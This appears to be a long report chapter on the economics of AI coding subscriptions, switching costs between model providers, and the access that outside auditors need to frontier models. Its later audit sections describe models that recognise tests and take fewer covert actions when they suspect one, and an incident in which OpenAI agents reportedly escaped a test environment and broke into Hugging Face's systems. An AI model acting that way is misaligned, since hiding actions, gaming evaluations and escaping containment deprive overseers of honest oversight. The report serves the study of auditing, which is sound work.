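Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason for the April change. In a post quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, he wrote that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API. The Next Web put a full day of an OpenClaw agent at $1,000 to $5,000 of API use, with no stated method, but an agent running around the clock will plainly use more than a person typing. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that flat rates in general pay off only while most subscribers use a small part of their allowance.

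Cherny's second reason was caching. An agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and at Anthropic's prices a cached token costs a tenth as much to read as a fresh one. If a task takes 100 steps and each repeats 100,000 tokens, reading them at Opus 5's list price costs $50 without caching and about $5 with it. Anthropic designed Claude Code to reuse cached text as much as possible, and Cherny said that outside tools bypassed this. A harness that caches badly could well cost several times as much to serve. That is a stronger reason to treat it differently than Anthropic's own pricing example suggests, since the saving there is a quarter.

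The plan limits should already deal with waste, which weakens this explanation. Megalaa and colleagues found that fresh and cached tokens use up the allowance at different rates, so a subscriber whose harness caches badly should reach the weekly limit sooner and bear at least part of the cost. Caching also cannot explain the May plan, which covered `claude -p` and the Agent SDK, both Anthropic's own software. Heavy automated use explains that plan better, but only in part. Zed's customers would have lost the flat rate if they used Claude Code through the editor's agent panel, even when working at the keyboard, but would have kept it if they ran Claude Code in a terminal window in the same editor.

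Steinberger saw a different motive and, after the April change, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own "closed harness" and then shutting out open-source tools, in a post that The Next Web quotes. He worked for OpenAI by then, so he had a stake in the dispute. Anthropic had been blocking outside harnesses since before OpenAI hired him. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". Others thought Anthropic had been lenient, since it could have closed the accounts or billed them for past use.

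Anthropic was short of computing power, and outside agents used a lot of it. But it could also have saved computing power by lowering the weekly limit for everyone or adding a surcharge for unattended use in any harness. Instead, it chose a rule that spared Claude Code. On 13 May, the day it announced the separate credit, it also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% for two months, which suggests that capacity was not its only concern.

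### Google's bans and OpenAI's welcome

Google treated the same practice more harshly. Around 12 February, subscribers who had connected OpenClaw or OpenCode to their plans lost access to Antigravity, Google's coding tool. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), some were paying $250 a month, and none got a warning or had an obvious way to appeal. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one subscriber reported that Google's support staff had told him he had used Antigravity's servers "to power a non-Antigravity product". On 27 February Google restored the accounts but kept the rule, according to a statement that DeepakNess (2026) reproduces. The terms for Google's command-line harness, in *Gemini CLI*, still name OpenClaw as an example of what can cause a user to lose the account.

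Within days of Anthropic's January block, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, said he was working with OpenAI so that Codex subscribers could use their plans inside OpenCode. OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing for well-known programmers. On 27 February, Anthropic offered maintainers of popular open-source projects six free months of its $200 plan, and OpenAI had matched the offer by 7 March (Willison, 2026, *Codex for Open Source*).

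On 13 May, OpenAI then opened a 30-day promotion that gave businesses two months of free use if they switched to Codex from a rival. The offer excluded people already on one of OpenAI's business plans, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026). Anthropic raised its weekly limits within hours, which both Tech Times and Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Pricing Wars*, interpreted as a response to the offer.

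On 9 June, shortly before the promotion closed, OpenAI released a version of the Codex app that offered new users an import from Claude Code during set-up. The import tool searches the computer for instruction files, connections to other software, automated checks and up to 30 days of past sessions, and converts what it can. Codex then opens a conversation in which an agent helps the user move the rest. TreeSoop, a software team, had already written a free program for the same purpose. In *claude2codex* (TreeSoop, 2026), the team describes paying about $700 a month for three Claude accounts and moving only its simpler work to Codex. It found the move annoying because Claude Code and Codex keep settings in different places and formats.

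### When a rival pays customers to leave

A provider can charge a customer at most the rival's price plus the cost of moving, as in Farrell and Klemperer's example. OpenAI lowered its price with free months and the cost of moving with the import tool. The invented programmer would have to spend $5,000 rebuilding a harness set-up and $1,000 rewording instructions for a new model. If an import tool did four fifths of the rebuilding, moving would cost $2,000, and two free months of a $200-a-month plan would reduce that to $1,600. Over one year, the most the old provider could charge without losing the programmer would fall from $700 a month to about $333.

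Import tools don't transfer a team's habits, and an instruction that worked well with Claude may work less well with GPT. The promotion is a sign that OpenAI thought customers faced switching costs, since otherwise it would not have needed to pay them to move. The theory of switching costs predicts introductory discounts of this kind, followed by less generous prices. A firm that moved in June because OpenAI's plan had the larger allowance would have found by October that the allowance had halved and that Claude's was now far larger. When prices change this fast, the saving may disappear before it covers even a small cost of switching.

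Competition did limit what Anthropic could take away. Megalaa and colleagues attribute its repeated retreats from planned cuts partly to the goodwill OpenAI had won by resetting its users' limits early. The Decoder made a similar guess about the June pause. Anthropic has never given that reason, so the only evidence is the timing and the judgement of people who follow the industry. Subscribers still ended the year with the allowance they had in May, and some also received a credit.

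The makers of independent harnesses did less well. After the January block, OpenCode started selling its own $200 plan, which reportedly bought access through an enterprise API, and Zed advised its customers to run Anthropic's harness inside its editor. Neither could offer Claude at the price Anthropic charged its own subscribers. OpenCode's best alternative was another provider's subscription. A programmer who wanted to keep using OpenCode at a flat rate could no longer do so with Claude, but could by switching to OpenAI's model. The restriction, which is supposed to hold customers, therefore ties them to Claude only if they have already settled into Claude Code.

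The flat-rate discount does not apply to Anthropic's largest customers. Enterprise seats include no tokens, and Anthropic bills all their usage at API rates, so a bank with a thousand engineers loses no discount when it moves them from Claude Code to OpenCode.

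## Other tools that hold customers, and how often customers switch

A bank that pays API rates doesn't lose a flat-rate discount when it switches providers, but switching may still be expensive if its provider holds months of agent memory or a model trained on the bank's records. The cost depends on what the provider stores and whether the bank can transfer it.

### Prompt caches

A prompt cache holds calculations that a model has already done on the opening part of a request. OpenAI says in its documentation that it stores these intermediate results, not the text, and can reuse them only if the next request starts exactly the same way. Another model can't use these results, so customers who switch models can't take their cache with them.

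OpenAI and Anthropic both charge extra to store text in a cache and much less to read it again. The rates below, from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, are multiples of each model's ordinary input price.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Storing text | 1.25, for 5 minutes | 1.25, for at least 30 minutes |
| Storing it for longer | 2, for an hour | 2.5, for at least 12 hours |
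| Reading it again | 0.025 | 0.05 |

In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of continuing a long conversation with another provider. They sent the same history to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a Qwen model that did not. The request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much at 10,000 tokens, 25 times as much at 100,000 and 26 times as much at 200,000.

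That high price for switching comes from losing the cached history. When neither model had the history cached, Qwen was about 44% cheaper at 100,000 tokens. The customer also pays the high price only on the first request, because the new provider then has a cache too.

At Fable 5.2's prices, rereading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs 2 cents, and storing it again costs $1. Moving to a rival with the same prices would therefore cost about $1 per open conversation. Anthropic also charges that $1 whenever more than five minutes pass between requests, so after a pause that long, switching costs no more than staying. A firm can avoid the cost of moving by letting its open conversations finish first.

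Unlike an ordinary loyalty discount, the discount also reflects a real saving for the provider. Lu and colleagues ran a small open model on a laptop's graphics chip and gave it about 65,000 tokens. Caching cut the time for a request from 48 seconds to a fifth of a second and made it 237 times cheaper to serve. The ratio would be different on a frontier provider's hardware, but rereading cached text is clearly much cheaper.

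Caches discourage customers from changing models in the middle of a task. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, changing models triggers a slow, uncached turn. Suppose an agent with 100,000 tokens of history hands one step from Fable 5.2 to the cheaper Sonnet 5.5. Reading the history then costs 20 cents instead of 2. Sonnet's output is $30 cheaper per million tokens, so the change saves money only if the step produces more than about 6,000 output tokens. Sending whole tasks to different models is usually better.

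Lu and colleagues suggest making part of the saving portable, though no provider offers this. The new provider would charge less for the older parts of a transferred conversation, using signed records to check their age. If the price fell by 5% with each round, a ten-round history would cost about 20% less to move.

### Memory, agents and tuned models

Besides hosted memory, a provider may offer a vector store, which keeps a customer's documents with a list of numbers for each passage. Software uses the numbers to find passages with similar meanings. Providers usually charge for the volume of data and sometimes for each search. A customer can move the text but often not the numbers, because different models calculate them differently. Recalculating them with a new model is cheap if the customer has kept the original documents. A customer who calculates the numbers using a model with published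 weights can move them too.

An agent's notes in hosted memory are harder to replace, since the provider may have the only copy. Some notes may also describe ways around one model's mistakes, which wouldn't help another model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that hosted memory and vector stores make it more expensive to leave, but doesn't measure by how much.

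A provider can store even an ordinary conversation. OpenAI lets customers continue one by sending the identifier of the last response instead of resending the history. A firm that logs every message can rebuild the conversation elsewhere, but it will lose some of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's recent models keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation by default, and the company's documentation implies that even another Claude model can't always read it. A rival's model would have only the visible messages and the results from tools.

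In a managed agent service, the provider runs the harness and the computer on which the agent works. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour, or less than $60 a month for an agent that runs continuously, so few firms would save money by having an engineer maintain a harness instead. But a firm that leaves the service needs a new harness, and has to move the agent's files and settings and restart unfinished tasks. It can make leaving easier by keeping its instructions and files in its own storage and giving the service copies.

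Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the customer's examples. Providers typically charge for the training and then for each token the tuned model reads or writes. A provider that keeps its weights secret can't hand over the tuned version without revealing them, so a customer who switches providers keeps only the examples and has to pay for training and testing again. With an open model, the customer can keep the tuned weights and take them to another host.

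Customers who stay with a provider also lose their tuned models when it retires the base model. Anthropic has already retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, on its own platform. Any customer who built on them had to reword instructions and run new tests even to stay with Anthropic. Much of that work would have been the same with a rival's model, so switching providers takes relatively little extra work when a model is retired.

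### Permissions and tests

A connector links an agent to another system, such as a calendar or a code repository. The provider or the customer stores login credentials for it and rules about what the agent may read or change. Providers often include connectors in the service, so customers mostly spend time on them rather than money. If the clinic-software firm wanted another company's agent to read patients' appointments, it would probably need a new contract and a security review. The firm could copy its list of rules, but the existing approvals wouldn't carry over.

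Test suites usually belong to the customer, and the provider charges only for the tokens used to run them. Suppose the firm tests a new model on 3,000 old messages, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. The test costs $48 at Fable 5.2's list price. If someone spends a minute checking each answer, the checking takes 50 hours.

The firm can avoid most of that checking if its tests are well designed. For example, a test can check whether the assistant proposed an available appointment with the right doctor, which works for any model. If the test instead compares the new answer with Claude's wording, it will fail a rival for harmless differences. A good test suite therefore makes it easier to switch models, even if the firm wrote it for Claude.

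### What shared interfaces can move

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connectors that Anthropic published in 2024. A company writes a small server that lists the available tools, and any harness that supports MCP can call them, so the company doesn't have to rewrite the connector for each provider. It still has to set up credentials and access rules. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) counts this MCP set-up among the switching costs that protect American AI companies. He et al. similarly note that MCP makes tools easier to connect but doesn't help with data in a hosted store.

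Many model providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer can sometimes switch providers by changing the address, the key and the model name in its software. This works best for simple exchanges of messages, because providers handle other features differently. OpenAI, for example, caches repeated text by default, whereas Anthropic does so only if the request turns caching on. If a firm moved its software from OpenAI to Anthropic without turning caching on, the software would run, but the firm would pay the full input price every time it resent the same text.

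Comparing prices per token can also be misleading, because models divide text differently. In Lu and colleagues' test at 100,000 tokens, the Qwen model split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's model did. At that ratio, the model that uses more tokens would cost slightly more even if its list price per token were 25% lower.

A customer can also make switching easier by paying for OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter charged 5.5% on prepaid credit, or about $1,100 for a firm that buys $20,000 of credit a month. The fee covers the technical connection, but the firm still has to reword its instructions and test each model.

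### Few customers leave, but many add a second provider

Switching providers seems to be uncommon. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. The figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* offers the explanation that companies add new providers but seldom replace existing ones. The market was also growing fast enough for a provider to lose share without losing customers. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate, also from Menlo, that businesses' spending on API access rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

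*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so this is like going from about two equal companies to about five. The same caution applies to this result, which shows that newcomers won business but not that they took it from anyone.

There is limited evidence that firms divide their work among several models (multihoming). Demirer and colleagues studied firms that bought models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, from July 2023 to June 2025. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to almost 50%, but most of the firms using several models still did over 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mostly experimenting.

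The Azure figures count models rather than providers, and nearly all the widely used closed models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that used two sizes of GPT counted as multihoming, while one that used GPT on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud did not. The figures therefore don't show how many firms could quickly move work to another provider.

Fradkin (2025) looked at two coding tools on OpenRouter, Cline and Roo Code, in *Demand for LLMs*, a study that the work with Demirer later replaced. People used each tool with a mix of models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The data covers each tool as a whole, so it can't distinguish people who use several models from people who each stick to one.

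### Loyalty where switching is easy

OpenRouter's customers can change models with very little technical work, so their behavior is useful for studying other reasons to stay with a provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers readily switched to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues found that use of the older model fell almost one for one as use of the new one rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

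Price and test scores don't fully explain that choice. Fradkin points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens when Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25, and that Claude scored 60.4% on a coding test without its extended reasoning, while Gemini scored 72.9%. Claude was still more popular in both coding tools. Customers may have seen qualities that the test missed, or the tools may have worked better with Claude. Customers may also have written their prompts to suit Claude, which would be a switching cost that OpenRouter doesn't remove.

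Taboga interprets a similar pattern as evidence of switching costs, citing a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025. In that study, closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. This is weak evidence for lock-in because OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models. Someone working on hard problems might reasonably pay a lot for the last 10% of performance, and others might not trust the open models.

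*State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The best models tend to be both expensive and popular, which hides the effect of price, so this figure is weak evidence that customers are locked in.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. On a given day, a host whose price was 1% lower handled about 1.1% more tokens. Their estimate was half as large without any adjustment for differences between models. Even 1.1% is a modest response, and part of it came from OpenRouter's software, which automatically favours cheaper hosts. Because the response was modest even when the product was identical and switching was very easy, a weak response to price is poor evidence of lock-in.

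No study has measured what customers do when a closed provider changes the price of a model they already use. In 2025, closed models changed price in only 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open models.

### When the saving is large enough

New models can still attract business quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each led the market at some point that year.

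Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, calculates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. Between January and July 2026, these models' traffic nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Most of the fall in their share therefore came from faster growth in other models' traffic, though some customers surely left.

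Taboga also gives the example of the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga concludes that switching costs are real, but that firms can overcome them when the saving is large enough.

Taboga's own data are share prices around two releases of Chinese models. After DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. After Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell only 2% and 5%. Taboga suggests that tools, customer relationships and switching costs protected the American companies. The price changes fit that explanation but can't show whether it is right, because other news moved markets in the same days and investors may simply have valued Anthropic's and OpenAI's better models.

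Coding tools offer more direct evidence, though mostly from individual cases. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consulting firm that paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences to Cursor, a coding tool that works with several providers' models. At renewal, Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million, but after hard bargaining the firm paid $250,000. Cursor would have had much less reason to give in if moving 800 people to another tool had cost anything close to the $1.3 million increase.

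The same firm expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing the year before, so it is becoming more dependent on Anthropic even though it resisted another supplier. The drug company Sanofi, whose renewal price rose about fivefold, also told reporters that Claude Code was a better deal.

Other firms are moving to open-source harnesses, which Constantin reports can cut coding bills by as much as 97%. Most of that saving probably comes from using a cheaper model with the new harness. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek, a saving of at least 95%.

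Some developers instead keep the harness and replace the model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that they run Claude Code with cheaper models, including OpenAI's. The hypothetical programmer could then keep the $5,000 set-up and spend only $1,000 on rewording instructions. Anthropic could make this harder, so it is a less reliable way to avoid lock-in than using a harness the programmer controls.

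### How strong the hold is

For plain API calls, lock-in looks weak. The customer already has its instructions and can keep its own records, and a cache is worth about a dollar per long conversation. Most of the work of switching is rewording the instructions and testing, and customers do much of that whenever they upgrade. The 11% who changed provider in a year are a poor measure of how many could have, since OpenRouter's customers often stay with a provider even when leaving is easy.

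Agent workflows with stored state are harder to move. In the earlier example, a firm that could save $3,000 a month needed about 17 months to recover the $50,000 cost of moving. The clinic-software firm might have to spend that much if it had to recover an agent's memory, repeat security reviews and replace a managed harness. If it only had to reword and test the patients' assistant, the move might cost $10,000, which the firm would recover in a little over three months. The leading model on OpenRouter typically keeps its place for a few months, so the firm could reasonably expect the saving to last long enough to pay for the smaller move, but not the larger one.

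These costs are invented, and nobody has published measurements of what firms spend to move agents with hosted memory. The evidence supports a moderate hold that grows as the provider accumulates state, though customers can still leave. The cost of moving also depends heavily on how the firm builds the agent. If the firm keeps the memory in its own files, uses MCP connectors and runs a harness that accepts any model, moving the agent may cost little more than moving the patients' assistant.

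## What auditors need that customers do not

A provider can charge a customer at most a rival's price plus the cost of switching, so that limit falls when the rival gets cheaper. An auditor who has to find out whether Claude deceives its users can't study a rival's model instead. Only Anthropic can grant access to Claude, so the most it could charge is whatever the auditor's funders would pay rather than go without the audit. Import tools, shared interfaces and portable memory lower a customer's switching costs, but they don't help this auditor.

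Auditors pay only the list price for the released model, and competition for customers keeps that price down. Competition also helps auditors whenever they need something else that customers buy. It doesn't help them get things that only auditors want, such as access to a half-trained version of Claude, because no customer would leave Anthropic for lack of it.

### Auditors who can do without one model

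Suppose an auditor ranks twenty models by how much they could help someone make a pathogen if their safeguards failed. The test requires special versions of the models, which some providers refuse to supply. The auditor can still publish the ranking without those models, and their providers may lose sales if buyers use it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies win government contracts and get better insurance terms. They also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. An auditor whose readers act on such conclusions has some bargaining power, much like a customer who can switch providers.

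A comparison that omits a model can't answer the question about that model. If it is the most widely used of twenty, the other nineteen results are a poor substitute. The omissions are also unlikely to be random. If five of the twenty models would be very helpful to an attacker, and the makers of four of those refuse access, the published ranking shows one dangerous model in sixteen when the true share is one in four. Participation was uneven at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, that Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and that nobody outside the companies seemed to be testing Chinese models before release.

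Researchers who study language models in general have more freedom to choose which ones they use. Goyal and colleagues used four models with published weights to study lie detection and could have picked four others. But their results varied a good deal between models, so anyone who wants to know whether the method works on Claude still needs Anthropic's permission to test it.

### What each side needs, and what is for sale

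The clinic-software firm and an auditor of the same closed model want different things from the model's provider. The last column shows whether they could get each one just by paying for it.

| Need | Clinic-software firm | Auditor | For sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Any that does the work | The one in question, released or not | Only after release |
| Raw chain of thought | Seldom | To tell inability from refusal or deceit | Generally not |
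| Reduced safeguards | No | To see what the model could do if safeguards failed | No, though some applicants get adjusted safeguards |
| Earlier checkpoints | No | To test the model before it is finished | No |
| A version that stays fixed | Useful | Essential during a test and for repeating it | Partly, until the provider changes or retires it |
| High rate limits | For daily traffic | For thousands of tests in a short time | Possibly, by negotiation |
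| Internals | No | To check what outputs don't reveal | Some token probabilities and fine-tuning; not weights or activations |
| Records of training and internal use | Seldom | To judge the company as well as the product | No |
| Right to publish | Seldom | Essential | A matter of contract, not price |

A customer wants whichever model works best for its purposes, but an auditor may want access to one that the public has never seen. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company runs many models at once, including unfinished ones, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examined only the best-known model could correctly find it well controlled and still miss a riskier one that the company's own staff use every day.

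Raw chain of thought helps auditors explain a low score. If a model fails most questions about making a virus, it may be unable to answer them, or it may be withholding the answers. The replies look alike in both cases, but the reasoning may differ. Charnock and colleagues list distinguishing these cases as one of the main benefits of reading the reasoning. The clinic-software firm has less use for the distinction because patients go without an answer either way.

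A version with reduced safeguards, often called a helpful-only model, has had little or no training to refuse requests. Auditors use it to estimate the worst that could happen if someone bypassed the public version's safeguards. It would also be valuable to an attacker, so providers have good reason not to sell it to the general public. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Checkpoints pose less of this risk, and they can show when a behaviour appeared or disappeared. If a model stops giving dangerous answers between two checkpoints, the auditor can ask whether it lost the knowledge or learned to refuse.

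Customers and auditors both prefer a model that stays the same, but a change does more damage to a test. Suppose an auditor puts 200 questions a day to a model for ten days, and the provider updates the model at the start of the sixth day. If the rate of dangerous answers falls from 8% to 2%, the auditor's overall result is 5%, which describes neither version. The auditor also has only half the planned data on the version now in use. A customer such as a clinic-software firm would welcome the same update as an improvement.

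Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models during tests, invalidating earlier results. Providers have also added new reasoning settings without warning, and requests to very large, slow models sometimes time out. Auditors often can't tell whether a model has changed. An early project, stampr-AI, tries to detect changes by checking a model's "fingerprint" through the API. Even if the model stays the same, a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for choosing between models can change how the product behaves.

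Low rate limits hurt auditors most when they are looking for rare behavior. If a model does something in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 50 requests a minute, that takes ten hours. If each conversation is an agent's task with 100 steps, it takes almost six weeks, and outside evaluators have often had one week. The same limit would let the clinic-software firm answer 72,000 messages a day.

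But special treatment would spoil some audits. An auditor testing whether a provider notices an attacker spreading a harmful job over several accounts has to look like an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues think this auditor mainly needs legal protection for breaking the terms of use, since higher limits or a dedicated connection would reveal the test. Auditors also need to keep their questions out of the provider's training data, because later tests are worthless once a model has learned the answers, but companies often decline to promise this.

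Of the things auditors need, company records are what customers need least. An auditor who tests only through the API cannot tell whether the servers that store the model's weights are secure, because the API can be very secure even when those servers are not. The auditor also cannot detect a large training run that the company hasn't announced. To check for one, an auditor has to compare the company's computing power with the work it says it did.

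In 2026, outside investigators had some of this deeper access, but not enough. They were investigating an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved, and they could not turn to another supplier because only OpenAI had the model.

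### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, and even the lowest includes things that no customer can buy. At Access Level 1, an auditor has only black-box access, but it starts before release and lasts at least 20 working days. The auditor can also test checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the raw chain of thought, and turn off the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block certain requests and replies. The provider shares basic information, such as the standing instructions it gives the model and the dual-use topics in the training data.

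Access Level 2 adds grey-box access. The auditor can fine-tune the model on any data, see how the safety classifiers respond, and read a detailed account of how the provider ran its own tests. The auditor also sees log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token and can replace much of the sampling. Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the dangerous answer. An auditor who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer, but an auditor with log-probabilities can read its probability after asking once.

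At Access Level 3, the auditor has white-box access, including the model's activations and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect the result. The auditor can also retrain the model towards a goal they choose, read the provider's full internal test reports and see a detailed breakdown of the training data. All this takes more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level of access for minor updates, the middle one for models that are much more capable than the last, and the highest when the decision to release depends on the result. In January 2026, they thought providers could clearly offer the middle level already, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

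Deeper access exposes more of a provider's secrets, which gives the provider a reason to refuse it unrelated to keeping customers. Researchers have used log-probabilities alone to work out details of a closed model's internal structure. An auditor who works for several companies might also carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues believe providers can manage most of these risks by letting auditors run white-box tools on the providers' own servers, so the weights never leave. They add that this takes staff time and that some privacy tools are still too slow for large models.

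Brundage and colleagues instead start by asking how much confidence an audit should give. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions through the API, chain of thought, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
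| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, interviews with staff | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

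An AAL-1 auditor might conclude after three weeks that there was no evidence the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also confirm that the company's own tests gave the results it reported and that it followed its rules for release. Only an AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable straight away. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be achievable during 2027 if investment began soon.

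Several contributors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in longer and deeper audits. But the limits they describe at AAL-1 are hard to dispute, because an auditor who takes the company's word for what it has trained can't discover that the company is lying.

Although the two scales measure different things, access should deepen in the same order on both. Higher levels cost more because they take more people and time. Even the lowest level on each scale requires an agreement with the provider, regardless of the auditor's budget.

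### Models that notice the test

The case for going beyond black-box access has become stronger because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it would pass and then behave differently in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, calls this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness and advises auditors to assume that it affects every black-box test.

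Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo, working with OpenAI, edited the written reasoning of the model o3 and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning actions that it hid from the people it worked for. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspicion of a test therefore made o3 take fewer covert actions, and a tester who could not edit the reasoning would have underestimated how often it took them.

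This experiment supports access to the raw chain of thought, including the ability to change it, but it did not require looking at o3's activations. For evidence on activations, Apollo Research relies on Anthropic's tests of its own model, Mythos Preview. The activations showed signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases where the model had not mentioned it. The model wrote down such a suspicion in only 0.8% of cases. A later Anthropic method, which translates activations into words, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. An auditor with only the model's written reasoning would have missed these unspoken cases.

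Anthropic has also used steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in the activations while the model runs. When it suppressed the patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Only Anthropic could do this, and outside auditors had to rely on its account of the result.

Apollo Research asks for parity, meaning that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the provider's own testers used, unless the provider can show that outside testers don't need it. At a minimum, Apollo wants raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. This is more than Charnock and colleagues include at their lowest level. Because parity uses the provider's own practice as the standard, nobody needs to settle in advance which methods auditors require. But it would not address risks that the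 provider had chosen not to examine.

### Three audits with different resources

Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access, queries and computing power together, whereas the dispute over access usually treats the auditor's other resources as fixed. The auditor in each run was a small neural network, called a probe, whose size represented computing power. The researchers ran the audit 64 times for every combination of resources on each of three tasks.

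A neural network computes its answer in layers. In all three tasks, the probe began with only the model's final output. It then got the raw score or probabilities behind that output, followed by the hidden layers, from the one nearest the output back towards the input.

#### Fairness

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no. Each took five numbers as input, one of which showed which of two groups a person belonged to. The auditor had to estimate the gap between the groups' rates of yes answers, using 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries and a probe with 500 to 200,000 parameters (adjustable numbers).

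For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where a gap of 1 means that one group always gets a yes and the other never does. Using a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Simple statistics explain most of this. Suppose an auditor puts half of *n* queries to each group and counts the yes answers. If each group gets a yes about half the time, the typical error in the gap is about

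1 ÷ √*n*,

which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100. The probe has also learned from other classifiers, so it can do better than counting, but it faces the same problem. The outputs already contain the information that the auditor wants, and the auditor needs more of them.

#### A developer who cheats

In the second task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender might hide a refusal this way, by reporting the model's approval of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. To make the cheating hard to spot, they chose substitute inputs that were close to the real ones and got the opposite answer with similar confidence.

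The auditor's score is how often it would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

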